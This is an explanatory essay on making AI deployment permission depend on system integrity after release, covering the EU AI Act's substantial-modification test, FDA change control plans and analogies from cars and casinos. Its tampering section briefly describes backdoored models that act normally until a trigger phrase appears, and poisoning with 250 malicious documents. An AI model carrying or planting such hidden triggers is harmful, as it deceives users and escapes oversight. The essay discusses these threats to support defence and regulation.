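# Making an AI system's permission to operate depend on its integrity after release

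## What it means to make permission depend on integrity

An integrity condition is a rule that makes an AI system's permission to operate depend on the system's state. If someone alters the system without authority, or its operator leaves a known flaw unpatched, the permission lapses or comes up for review. Permission here means any revocable right, such as a licence, access to a market, a government contract, or an account with the company that hosts the model. Other fields have long had such rules. An aircraft, for example, may not fly without a certificate of airworthiness. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a similar certificate for AI.

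The case for the rule starts with the limits of testing. Developers mostly test a system before release, under controlled conditions that don't hold once people use it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input. The system also changes after testing, as customers adjust it, its maker updates it, and people sometimes attack it.

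The rule is harder to apply to AI than to an aircraft because it is not obvious where an AI system begins and ends, and because everyone wants many of the changes that happen after release.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is built around a model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. There are often billions of weights, and they are set through training rather than by hand. Nobody can tell what the model will do just by looking at them. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of data.

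An AI model needs other components to become a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define the model as the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them, and assign everything else to the system.

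Consider an invented example. A hospital's emergency department has a triage assistant: a nurse types a note about a new patient, and the assistant suggests how soon a doctor should see them. The model runs on its provider's servers, and the hospital pays for access. (A real system of this kind would count as high-risk in the EU, because Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage.)

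| Part | In the triage assistant | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that turn the nurse's note into a suggested priority | After fine-tuning, the same note may get another priority |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that go to the model with every request, such as "when in doubt, rate higher" | Without that line, borderline patients move down the queue |
| Retrieval data | The hospital's protocols, which the software looks up and adds to the request | An outdated protocol leads to outdated advice |
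| Tools | Connections to patient records and the laboratory | If a renamed field comes back empty, the model works from less |
| Filters | Checks that block some outputs, such as drug doses | A stricter filter may hold back valid answers |
| Serving software | The programs and drivers that run the model | Lower numerical precision can tip a case near a cut-off |

Only the top row involves the weights, but a change in any row can alter what the nurse sees. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a provider can serve a lower-precision copy of a model under the same name, or send traffic to a different version by editing a routing rule. They also measured how much software a typical system relies on, and found that their reference set of 48 open-source projects pulls in 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A ban on changing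 any of this software would last only until one of those packages issued a new release.

In September 2025 a Shanghai court relied on this distinction when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's model, and they argued that the model could produce such text anyway. The developers had not changed the model itself, but Sun and colleagues recount that the court looked at what they had done around it, including their changes to the system prompt and how they had configured the model's safety limits.

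The most obvious integrity check is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. An inspector could compare hashes to check whether the weights are the approved ones. In a case like AlienChat, the weights would have passed. An inspector could also hash the prompts and filter settings, and Cesarano and Monperrus want operators to identify the whole assembly this way. But a hash doesn't show how a file was made. An outsider can't check that by repeating the training and comparing the results, because two runs of the same training procedure give different weights.

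### Four events after release

Suppose the triage assistant has passed its tests and gone into service. The hospital finds that the assistant rates sprained ankles as too urgent, and fine-tunes the model on the hospital's past triage decisions through a service from the provider. This is modification by a user. The hospital does it openly and for a good reason, but the tests covered the earlier weights.

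Tampering is different because the person responsible wants to hide it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides it into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Ordinary performance tests would probably catch a sabotaged assistant that missed strokes, but a subverted one might behave perfectly until a particular phrase appeared in a note. An attacker can subvert a model without breaking into the provider's servers. The paper cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

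The provider may also replace the model, either because it has better weights or because it wants to stop paying for the old ones. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, reports that providers do not always publish a list of changes when they update a hosted model, and that they retire versions within twelve to eighteen months of general availability. One query in a business system often passes through several separate model calls, such as a safety check, a rewriting step and the answer itself. Each call has its own prompt, and the hospital would have to check them all again after the model changed. If something went wrong, the hospital could restore its old prompts but not the provider's old model.

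The assistant can also get worse while every file stays the same. Interviewees in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described models that failed in use, and the study lists new treatment guidelines and a switch of laboratory hardware among the causes.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, measured this kind of degradation in four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation, excluding any system that had been retrained or had its threshold changed. One system estimates the risk of sepsis in emergency and ward patients. Before release, its calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks match real ones, was 0.99, against an ideal of 1. It fell to 0.86 in the first six months of use and later to 0.69, meaning the estimates had become too extreme. The model's ability to rank patients by risk barely changed in those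 first six months, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have noticed the problem late. The decline correlated with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. This is a correlation in four systems, but the mechanism is plausible.

A much larger study shows that a system's results can worsen even when little has gone wrong inside the software. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospital admission or death. They applied the original formula to data from 2016 to 2021. Among the patients it flagged, the share who went on to be admitted or die fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false alarms rose by an estimated 18,288. But the formula caught about 48% of the patients who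 were admitted or died at both the start and the end of the period. The main change was that fewer patients were admitted or died, so a list of fixed length contained more false alarms.

### Integrity in the security triad

Security specialists group their goals into confidentiality, integrity and availability, which they call the CIA triad. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, such as the weights or the nurse's notes. Availability means that the system runs when someone needs it. NIST's glossary takes its definition of integrity from US law, as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Banerjee and Aarne apply this to AI, where it includes guarding the weights, the training data and the machines that train and run the model. They think integrity gets the least attention of the three. An outage costs a company money at once, and the theft of weights has at least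 prompted a framework for defence, but nothing comparable exists for secret changes.

Whether a change is "improper" under that definition depends on who had the authority to make it, so an integrity condition has to name that party. Tampering is improper by anyone's standard. The hospital's fine-tuning is proper if its contract allows it. The provider's update is proper from the provider's side, though the hospital may never have agreed to it. A model that degrades without being changed keeps its integrity. The sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study would have passed every integrity check while its estimates went wrong.

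Making permission depend on integrity also reduces availability. If the triage assistant loses permission at three in the morning, the emergency department must work without it, whether or not the suspected tampering was real.

### Who can grant permission, and what they can take away

A regulator can bar an AI system from a market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT in the country over its handling of personal data, including data used in training. The service returned in April, after OpenAI added disclosures and new rights for users. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from past training. The regulator therefore withdrew and restored permission for the service without any publicly known change to the underlying model.

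A public buyer's power is narrower, since it covers only the buyer's own contracts and payments, but the buyer can write the terms itself. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told US agencies to put conditions on political bias into new contracts for large language models. The same kind of contract term would work for tampering. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that agencies are to identify which terms are material to payment, so that they can end the contract of a vendor who refuses to correct a breach.

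The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, went further in a draft clause of March 2026. According to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, contractors would have to notify the government of certain changes to their AI systems, and the government could suspend a system for "performance issues". A revised draft in June would let the government run unannounced automated tests, on benchmarks it need not disclose beforehand, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Unlike an integrity check, a surprise test can catch a change in behaviour without anyone knowing which part of the system has changed.

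A developer that hosts the model can take away the hospital's access. It can close the hospital's account for breaking the terms of use, or retire the version the hospital depends on, which ends the permission even though the hospital has done nothing wrong. A developer that has published the weights for download keeps whatever rights its licence gives it, but has no technical means of shutting off a downloaded copy.

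Saparning's certificate would put the decision in one place. The proposal treats a deployment as a combination of six things:

$$S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)$$

The certificate covers six things: the model, its data, the actions available to it, the human oversight, the technical controls and the intended use. An assessor scores the combination from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and approves it only if the lowest score clears a threshold set for that country and field. (As written, this rule would make a dangerous system easier to approve, so the risk score needs to be inverted.) The certificate has an expiry date, and the issuer can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a drift in the model or a change in the law. The scheme is a blueprint and is not in operation. It is useful because permission depends on all six things together, so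 a new prompt or a missing human reviewer can count as a change, just as new weights do.

### Unmodified, patched, uncorrupted

People who call for integrity may want a system to be unmodified, patched, or uncorrupted. A system is unmodified if it is identical to the one that somebody approved. It is patched if its operator has installed the fixes for known flaws. It is uncorrupted if nobody has secretly or improperly changed it at any stage, including training.

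A system cannot stay both unmodified and patched for long, because a patch is a modification. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes the triage assistant disregard chest pain, and the provider issues new weights that fix it. The old version is unmodified but has a known vulnerability, and nobody has approved the patched version, so the hospital breaks one of the two requirements whichever it runs. Ordinary software maintenance causes the same problem. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of the chip maker NVIDIA, whose ready-made software environments many AI systems build on. When NVIDIA patches one of them, it changes the running conditions of every system built on it.

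Keeping a system patched can also conflict with keeping it uncorrupted. Early in 2026, attackers got into the release process of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. It carried valid signatures because the legitimate build system had produced it. The operators at risk were those who quickly installed the newest version. A hash check also won't detect that someone poisoned a model during training, before it was approved, because the model will match its approved hash for as long as it runs.

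The usual repair is to forbid only changes made without authority. A patch is then acceptable once the right person has agreed to it, which leaves open who that person is, how fast they must decide and which changes are too small to bother them with. (EU law has a term for the ones that are not too small, "substantial modification".)

There are four main views on how to settle this. Under the first, an authority approves one version of a system and must reassess it after any significant change. New weights, for example, could not be used until someone had tested them.

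Others would have the authority approve a plan that lists the changes the maker expects to make and the tests each must pass. The maker could then make those changes without asking again. *AEGIS*, a framework for medical AI, applies such preset limits to a sepsis model. An update fails if the updated model catches less than 65% of true cases, and one that barely meets that minimum goes to clinicians for review.

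A third group would drop approval and put continuing duties on the company instead. The company would have to tell customers and regulators what it changes, report serious incidents and keep fixing flaws, or face fines or court orders.

The last view is that everything must be settled before release, at least for models whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are public, people can copy and alter them on their own machines, and withdrawing permission stops only those who choose to comply. A hospital that had downloaded its triage model could keep running it for years after the maker withdrew permission.

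## The case for approving one version and reassessing changes

A test result is evidence about the version that the testers ran. Suppose the provider of the triage assistant tries it on 5,000 old patient notes and finds that it misses 2% of the urgent cases. The provider measured that rate with one set of weights, one system prompt and one set of filters. If any of them changes, the true rate might still be 2%, but nobody has measured it.

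*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-driven robots, sets out the general principle that nobody should presume evidence from one configuration still holds after a material change. On this view, even a well-supported claim that a robot is safe covers only a particular configuration doing particular tasks in a particular environment. This principle is hard to dispute, and it is the core of the case for tying permission to an identified version.

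An engineer can sometimes avoid new tests by reasoning about the change. New paint doesn't affect a car's brakes, so nobody repeats the brake tests. But that reasoning depends on knowing which parts of the car affect the brakes, and nobody knows the parts of a neural network that well. After the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on sprained ankles, it can find out only by testing whether the assistant still handles chest pain the same way.

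Version approval also requires the company that wants a change to show that the new version is acceptable. Without such a rule, a regulator must first find out that something changed and then show that the change did harm. Version approval also helps accident investigators, who can load the approved version after a death in the waiting room and run the patient's note through it again.

The hard part is deciding which changes should require reassessment. A rule that suspended the triage assistant whenever someone corrected a typo in its prompt would be impractical. The EU's AI Act contains a legal test for deciding which changes qualify.

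### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include the triage assistant and software that sorts CVs, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as an example. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

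Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. Going by the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider can work through it as four questions:

1. Did the change happen after the system went on the market or into service?
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not substantial, and the test ends here.
3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements?
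4. Does it modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

An unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider therefore has some control over how easily a later change will count as substantial.

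Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the deployer that already uses it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The hospital would still need a new assessment if it kept its altered assistant in-house. According to the Commission's *Recital 128* page, the changed system counts as a new AI system, so the old assessment no longer covers it.

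Under the recital, a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, is enough to trigger a formal assessment. Article 3(23) is narrower and requires that compliance "is affected". The article's wording should count for more, because recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding on their own. Under that wording, though, the provider often has to test a new version to find out whether it needs a formal assessment. In practice this probably means a short round of tests after every change and a full assessment after only a few changes.

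"Approve" is also too strong a word for most cases. For nearly all the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The exception is biometrics, where some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government to do assessments. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other uses. A triage assistant that also counts as a medical device would follow the procedure in the medical device rules, which may well involve an outside assessor. After a change, an independent assessor might therefore inspect a hospital's system, while the vendor of a retailer's screening tool would only add a new file to its own records.

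### Where the test comes from

The EU borrowed the idea from its rules on ordinary products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces it to the Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide" to applying those rules. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

Under the Blue Guide, an altered product counts as a new one when it meets three criteria:

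- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone supplies the altered product to others or puts it into service.

The second criterion has no exact counterpart in the AI Act. Suppose an update makes the triage assistant more accurate for elderly patients and no worse for anyone else. Under the Blue Guide, the risk hasn't increased, so the product doesn't count as new unless the update has introduced a different kind of hazard. Under the AI Act, a lawyer could argue that any unplanned change in accuracy "affects" compliance, even an improvement. Reading the Act in light of the Blue Guide would mean that providers didn't have to reassess clear improvements, but someone would still have to show that the update was a clear improvement.

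The Blue Guide also limits the work involved in a new assessment. A manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect, and it has to update the technical documentation only where the modification has an impact. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. This approach works well when a product has separable parts. A new filter on the triage assistant can be tested mostly by itself, but new weights could affect every answer, so the provider would struggle to identify any aspect that didn't need retesting.

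The guide is not binding, but similar definitions have entered binding law. Schnurr points to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, and to the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act treats an update as substantial, rather than routine, if it brings new or increased risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, such as a new route for attackers. By that logic, a patch that fixes a vulnerability and introduces no others is routine. Applying this test to AI would remove much of the conflict between keeping a system unmodified and keeping it patched.

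### Dates and missing guidelines

None of this yet binds providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to set up their part of the system. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The original general date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Omnibus rewrote the part of Article 43 on regulated products but did not change the duty to reassess.

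For systems already on the market before those dates, the high-risk rules generally apply only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. This gives the provider of an old screening tool a reason to leave it as it is, because an overhaul that made the tool fairer could bring it under the Act for the first time.

The European Commission must also publish guidelines on substantial modification. The amended text on its *Article 96* page sets no deadline for them, though it sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product law. In January 2026, the Commission promised in *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) to publish guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. By early December, it had apparently published neither a draft nor a final text on substantial modification. It has moved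 faster on the Cyber Resilience Act, publishing the guidance announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

Schnurr's most useful suggestion for the missing guidelines is a pair of lists with examples of changes that do and don't count. EU medical device authorities have published similar lists for software, alongside a decision flowchart. Schnurr also wants the guidelines to cover changes in who oversees a system, as well as changes to the model, its tools and its safeguards.

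### A job-screening tool and five changes

Schnurr applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The vendor has assessed the system only for comparing candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a set list of skills. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to decide which existing employees to promote. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the model was not trained on, and adds a feature that evaluates candidates from video recordings.

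Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, assuming the vendor's assessment did not anticipate it. That seems right, because promotion is a separate high-risk use from recruitment, so the purpose has changed. The new data and the video feature could also affect accuracy and bias, which would be enough even if the purpose had stayed the same.

Schnurr then describes four smaller changes and leaves them open.

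The retailer keeps using the system for outside applicants, with no new data or features, but now uses it for every job it advertises. If the vendor's documents specify entry-level shop jobs, ranking accountants is outside the assessed purpose, and the change looks substantial. If they give the purpose as "recruitment", it probably isn't. However, Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, and the retailer hasn't altered it, so every hash would still match. A regulator might instead treat this as a deployer ignoring the instructions.

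HR occasionally retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The weights change each time, and accuracy may shift a little between demographic groups. This still looks routine if the vendor planned for retraining and the results stay within the limits it assessed, because the Act exempts changes that a provider has determined in advance. Without such a plan, a shift that made the tool noticeably less accurate for one group would affect compliance. Small shifts are harder to judge, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for them.

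**New settings.** HR uses the vendor's controls to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. This change is probably routine, since a vendor that supplies adjustable settings can be expected to foresee that customers will adjust them. But the vendor should have tested the whole range. For instance, doubling the weight given to unbroken employment could push parents returning to work down the ranking, and a vendor that had tested only the default settings would have no evidence about that.

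**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. Of the four changes, this one looks most clearly substantial, because accuracy is among the high-risk requirements and the existing test results are for the old model. The vendor could avoid reassessment only if it had planned for the swap, and it is doubtful whether anyone can meaningfully plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. If accuracy only went up, the argument about improvements applies again.

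In these cases, the size of the technical change is a poor guide to whether the system needs reassessment. Retraining may be routine even though it alters the weights. Using the system to rank accountants may be a substantial change, but it alters nothing in the system itself. A regulator that relied on hashes alone would flag some harmless changes and miss some serious ones. Version approval needs a written account of what the version is for as well as a way to identify it.

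The outcome also depends heavily on the vendor's first assessment. Schnurr observes that vendors can choose how broadly to define it, and so decide in advance how much reassessment they and their customers will face. A broad assessment is acceptable if the testing is equally broad. An authority should closely examine an assessment that covers all recruitment but includes tests only on shop assistants.

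### What counts as the version

Schnurr's second example shows a difficulty with approving systems one at a time. A hospital has several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its score goes to a second system, which suggests an anaesthetic dose, and to a third, which monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. The ward system uses looser alarm thresholds for patients with low scores so that staff don't get too many alarms.

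The first vendor then recalibrates its risk model on newer patients, under a plan that its assessment covered. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now means something slightly different, and the ward system may be receiving inputs outside the range on which its vendor validated it. The ward system's alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed that system. No one would have assessed how the three systems work together, although each would have a valid assessment of its own.

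A regulator could approve the hospital's whole chain as one version, but then any vendor's update could trigger a review of the entire surgical pathway. A better rule might require each vendor to tell the others before changing an output they rely on. Schnurr finds that the AI Act largely leaves open how companies in such a chain should notify each other.

The test for substantial modification compares a changed system with the version that was assessed, but a general-purpose chatbot has no high-risk assessment to serve as the baseline. For modified general-purpose models, the EU looks at computing power instead. Version approval therefore suits a triage assistant or a screening tool much better than it suits ChatGPT.

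### A certificate that can be revoked

In the EU, people have to go through documents to check whether a system is still covered. Saparning's certificate is meant to spare them this, because software can read it. The scheme, called the AI Deployment Authorisation Score, would work roughly as follows for the triage assistant.

The applicant submits evidence such as test reports, records of where the data came from, and a monitoring plan. The scheme's software stores each document with a timestamp and a hash, and does not start scoring if a required type of evidence is missing. The scores, the decision and a list of the evidence go into an audit package. The issuer signs a certificate containing the hash of this package, the approved scope and any conditions, such as a requirement that a nurse be able to veto the assistant.

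A hospital or an insurer could look up the certificate's status at any time, and the issuer would publish each revocation in a log that nobody can edit without being detected. The issuer could revoke a certificate because the system had changed beyond its approved scope or because some of the evidence turned out to be false. It could also do so because the regulator had raised the thresholds, in which case an unmodified system would lose permission. Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover systems without a valid certificate.

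A hash mismatch would expose an audit that was altered after filing, but not one that was false from the beginning, so it would catch fewer fake audits than Saparning expects. A larger gap is that the certificate's listed contents include a hash of the paperwork but no fingerprint of the weights. If the provider swapped the model, the certificate would still show as valid until someone noticed and told the issuer.

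Revocation also needs a fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, which can cause harm if it stops immediately. A certificate for such a system should specify what happens in the minutes after the certificate is withdrawn.

This is one author's design, and Saparning reports no trial of it. Its parts are familiar from web security, so the technical side is plausible. It is unknown whether regulators could set sensible thresholds, or whether different assessors would give the same system the same scores.

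### Cars and slot machines

Regulators already tie permission to identified software in at least two industries.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates in road vehicles. Before selling a model of car, its maker needs type approval, an official decision that the model meets the rules. The software behind each approval can carry an identification number called an RXSWIN. The X stands for the relevant regulation, so the number for steering software, which falls under Regulation No. 79, is an R79SWIN. Before sending out an update, the maker must work out whether it affects anything the approval covered. If the update requires an extended or new approval, the number must also change. Inspectors can read the number through a standard port in the car. The maker also keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number, with data for checking that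 they are intact.

Most updates, such as a new music app, don't change the R79SWIN, which identifies a car's steering software. A maker can therefore update its cars often without returning to the approval authority each time. An AI provider could do the same for filters, prompts and tools by listing and numbering the ones that affect safety. It could not do this inside a language model, because the weights don't divide into parts that affect safety and parts that don't.

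An RXSWIN is also only a label that the maker assigns. If someone altered the steering software but left the number unchanged, the vehicle would still pass a check that only reads the number through the port. The regulation therefore requires makers to protect the numbers against tampering and to hold a certificate for their whole update process, which they must renew at least every three years.

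Casino regulators check the software itself. Many use GLI-11, a standard for gaming machines from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International. It requires that an outside device be able to verify a machine's critical software, so the check doesn't rely on the machine's own report. A laboratory tests a version and records its signature, a fingerprint much like a hash. An inspector on the casino floor then computes the signature of the program in the machine and compares the two. A mismatch is grounds for taking the machine out of play.

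This is close to a pure integrity condition, and it works because slot machines are unusually easy to govern. An inspector can examine the machine in person, and the program determines the odds, so if the program matches the approved version, the odds are the ones the laboratory checked. The triage assistant is harder to govern because it runs on the provider's servers and can get worse when its patients change, even if its program stays the same.

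Even casinos have had trouble with insiders. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's casino regulator, the Gaming Control Board, rigged slot machines to pay out after a particular sequence of coins. His job included finding flaws in gaming software. In the terms Banerjee and Aarne use for AI, this was subversion with a hidden trigger.

### Whether models change too often

The most common objection is that AI changes too fast for repeated assessment. Schnurr sees frequent updates as intrinsic to how companies build AI systems and warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage them from improving their products. Large technology companies share this worry, but it is still reasonable. For example, a vendor that found a way to reduce its tool's bias against older applicants might withhold the fix to avoid a new assessment.

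But the objection is weaker than it looks for high-risk systems. Only substantial changes need a new assessment, and under the Blue Guide, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a regulator. A provider that releases a new model every month can also keep the old version running in an emergency department until it has finished testing the new one. Hosting old versions costs money, but hospitals would probably rather pay for that than recheck all their prompts every month.

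Urgent security fixes are a harder case, because if attackers are already using a flaw in the approved version, patients remain exposed during reassessment. It is sensible to let the provider install the fix immediately and finish the assessment afterwards, within a fixed period. This weakens the rule, since a careless or dishonest provider could call any update urgent, but keeping a version that attackers are exploiting would be worse.

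A rule that ignores small changes also has to account for their cumulative effect. Suppose each monthly retraining of the screening tool lowers the share of applicants over fifty who reach the shortlist by half a percentage point. No single update looks substantial, yet after a year the share has fallen by six points. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. It would be simpler to compare every update with the last assessed version instead of the previous month's release. This would show the decline as it accumulated, but would require keeping the old version and its test data.

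The objection is strongest when changes are frequent and similar. If a tool is retrained in the same way each month, twelve full assessments a year would mostly produce paperwork. Each new model would need to pass the same tests, and an assessor could set those tests and their pass marks once, before the first retraining.

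## The case for approving planned changes in advance

A company that retrains its system every month knows in advance what data it will add, which parts of the model it will change, and what the new version must do at least as well as the old one. An authority can therefore review the plan once instead of assessing each version.

A model's estimates can become less reliable even if nobody changes it, as happened with the sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study. Retraining on recent patients might have helped, but a rule that made every retraining slow and expensive would have given the hospital a reason to accept the decline. SAGES, an American surgeons' society, similarly warns in its white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements to surgical AI.

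Setting the tests in advance also makes them harder to game. A company that has spent three months on an update wants to release it, and if it picks the test afterwards, it may pick one that the update happens to pass. Medical researchers register trials before starting them for much the same reason. A planned change can therefore face a stricter test than an unplanned one, even though it needs no new approval.

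### The FDA's change plans

The most developed scheme of this kind belongs to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Significant changes generally need another application. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three-part plan of the December 2024 version.

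A maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA authorises the two together.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the maker plans to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. Retraining on more data of the same kind or adding support for a new make of scanner may qualify. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

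The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and includes the pass marks for the tests. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original guards against small losses that add up over many updates.

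If a version fails its tests, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. However, *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a release. The maker may test again if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That is sensible when a corrupted file spoiled the test, but a maker that retests often enough on the same cases may eventually pass by luck. A careful protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh data.

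The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and explains how the tests deal with those risks. The maker also describes how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

Although the guidance isn't binding, an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from the plan, its device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. The plan is therefore a kind of integrity condition that permits changes but governs how they are made. To check such a device, an inspector would need a list of hashes, one for each version released under the plan, much like the register that car makers keep for their software.

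### An alarm for intensive care

The FDA illustrates the guidance with six hypothetical devices. One is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA only sketches the plan and uses letters in place of figures, so the numbers and some details below are invented.

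**Description of modifications.** The maker will retrain the model every year on new recordings of the same signals. The original model's sensitivity, the share of emergencies it detects, is 90%. A new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must be no more than 2 percentage points below the original's.

**Modification protocol.** The maker collects 2,000 recorded emergencies from hospitals that supplied no training data, and runs both the original and the new version on them. Because a lucky sample could hide a real loss, the maker must show that the loss is smaller than 2 points even after allowing for chance:

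$$L\,(Se_{\text{new}} - Se_{\text{original}}) > -2$$

Here $Se$ is the sensitivity in percent, and $L$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference. Suppose the original catches 1,800 of the emergencies. The new version misses 50 of those but catches 40 that the original missed, so its sensitivity is 89.5%. The interval runs from about −1.4 to +0.4 points, and the new version passes. With only 200 emergencies and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −3.4 to +2.4, and the maker would have to reject the update even though the measured loss is still half a point. To release updates under such a plan, a maker has to pay for a large enough test.

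**Impact assessment.** Nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones. The main risk is that the model has learned to ignore a pattern that matters in a small group, such as patients with pacemakers. The maker could set a separate limit for that group and track missed emergencies after release.

If the new version passes, the maker updates the label, tells the hospitals, files a record and releases it without asking the FDA.

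If patients have changed so much that the original now catches only 80% of emergencies, a new version that catches 79% could still pass this test. A fixed minimum like the one in *AEGIS* would prevent this.

### Changes that need a new application

The FDA also describes a case in which the retrained alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application to add prediction to the device's approved uses, because its plan contained no method for testing predictions.

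A plan can't change the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the patients or conditions the device is meant for don't belong in a plan either. In another of the FDA's examples, software analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors, and the plan lets the maker add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The maker would have to submit a new application to add a heat-sensing camera or to offer a version for patients to use by themselves.

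A planned change also needs a new application if the maker doesn't carry it out the way the plan describes. In a third example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in its protocol. The new standard might be just as good, but the FDA hasn't reviewed it. Revising the plan generally requires authorisation too. The maker keeps its own records of changes that were too small to need an application in the first place.

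US law also limits how far an unreviewed change can spread. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan. Once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application, competitors can use that version for comparison.

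### How many devices have a plan

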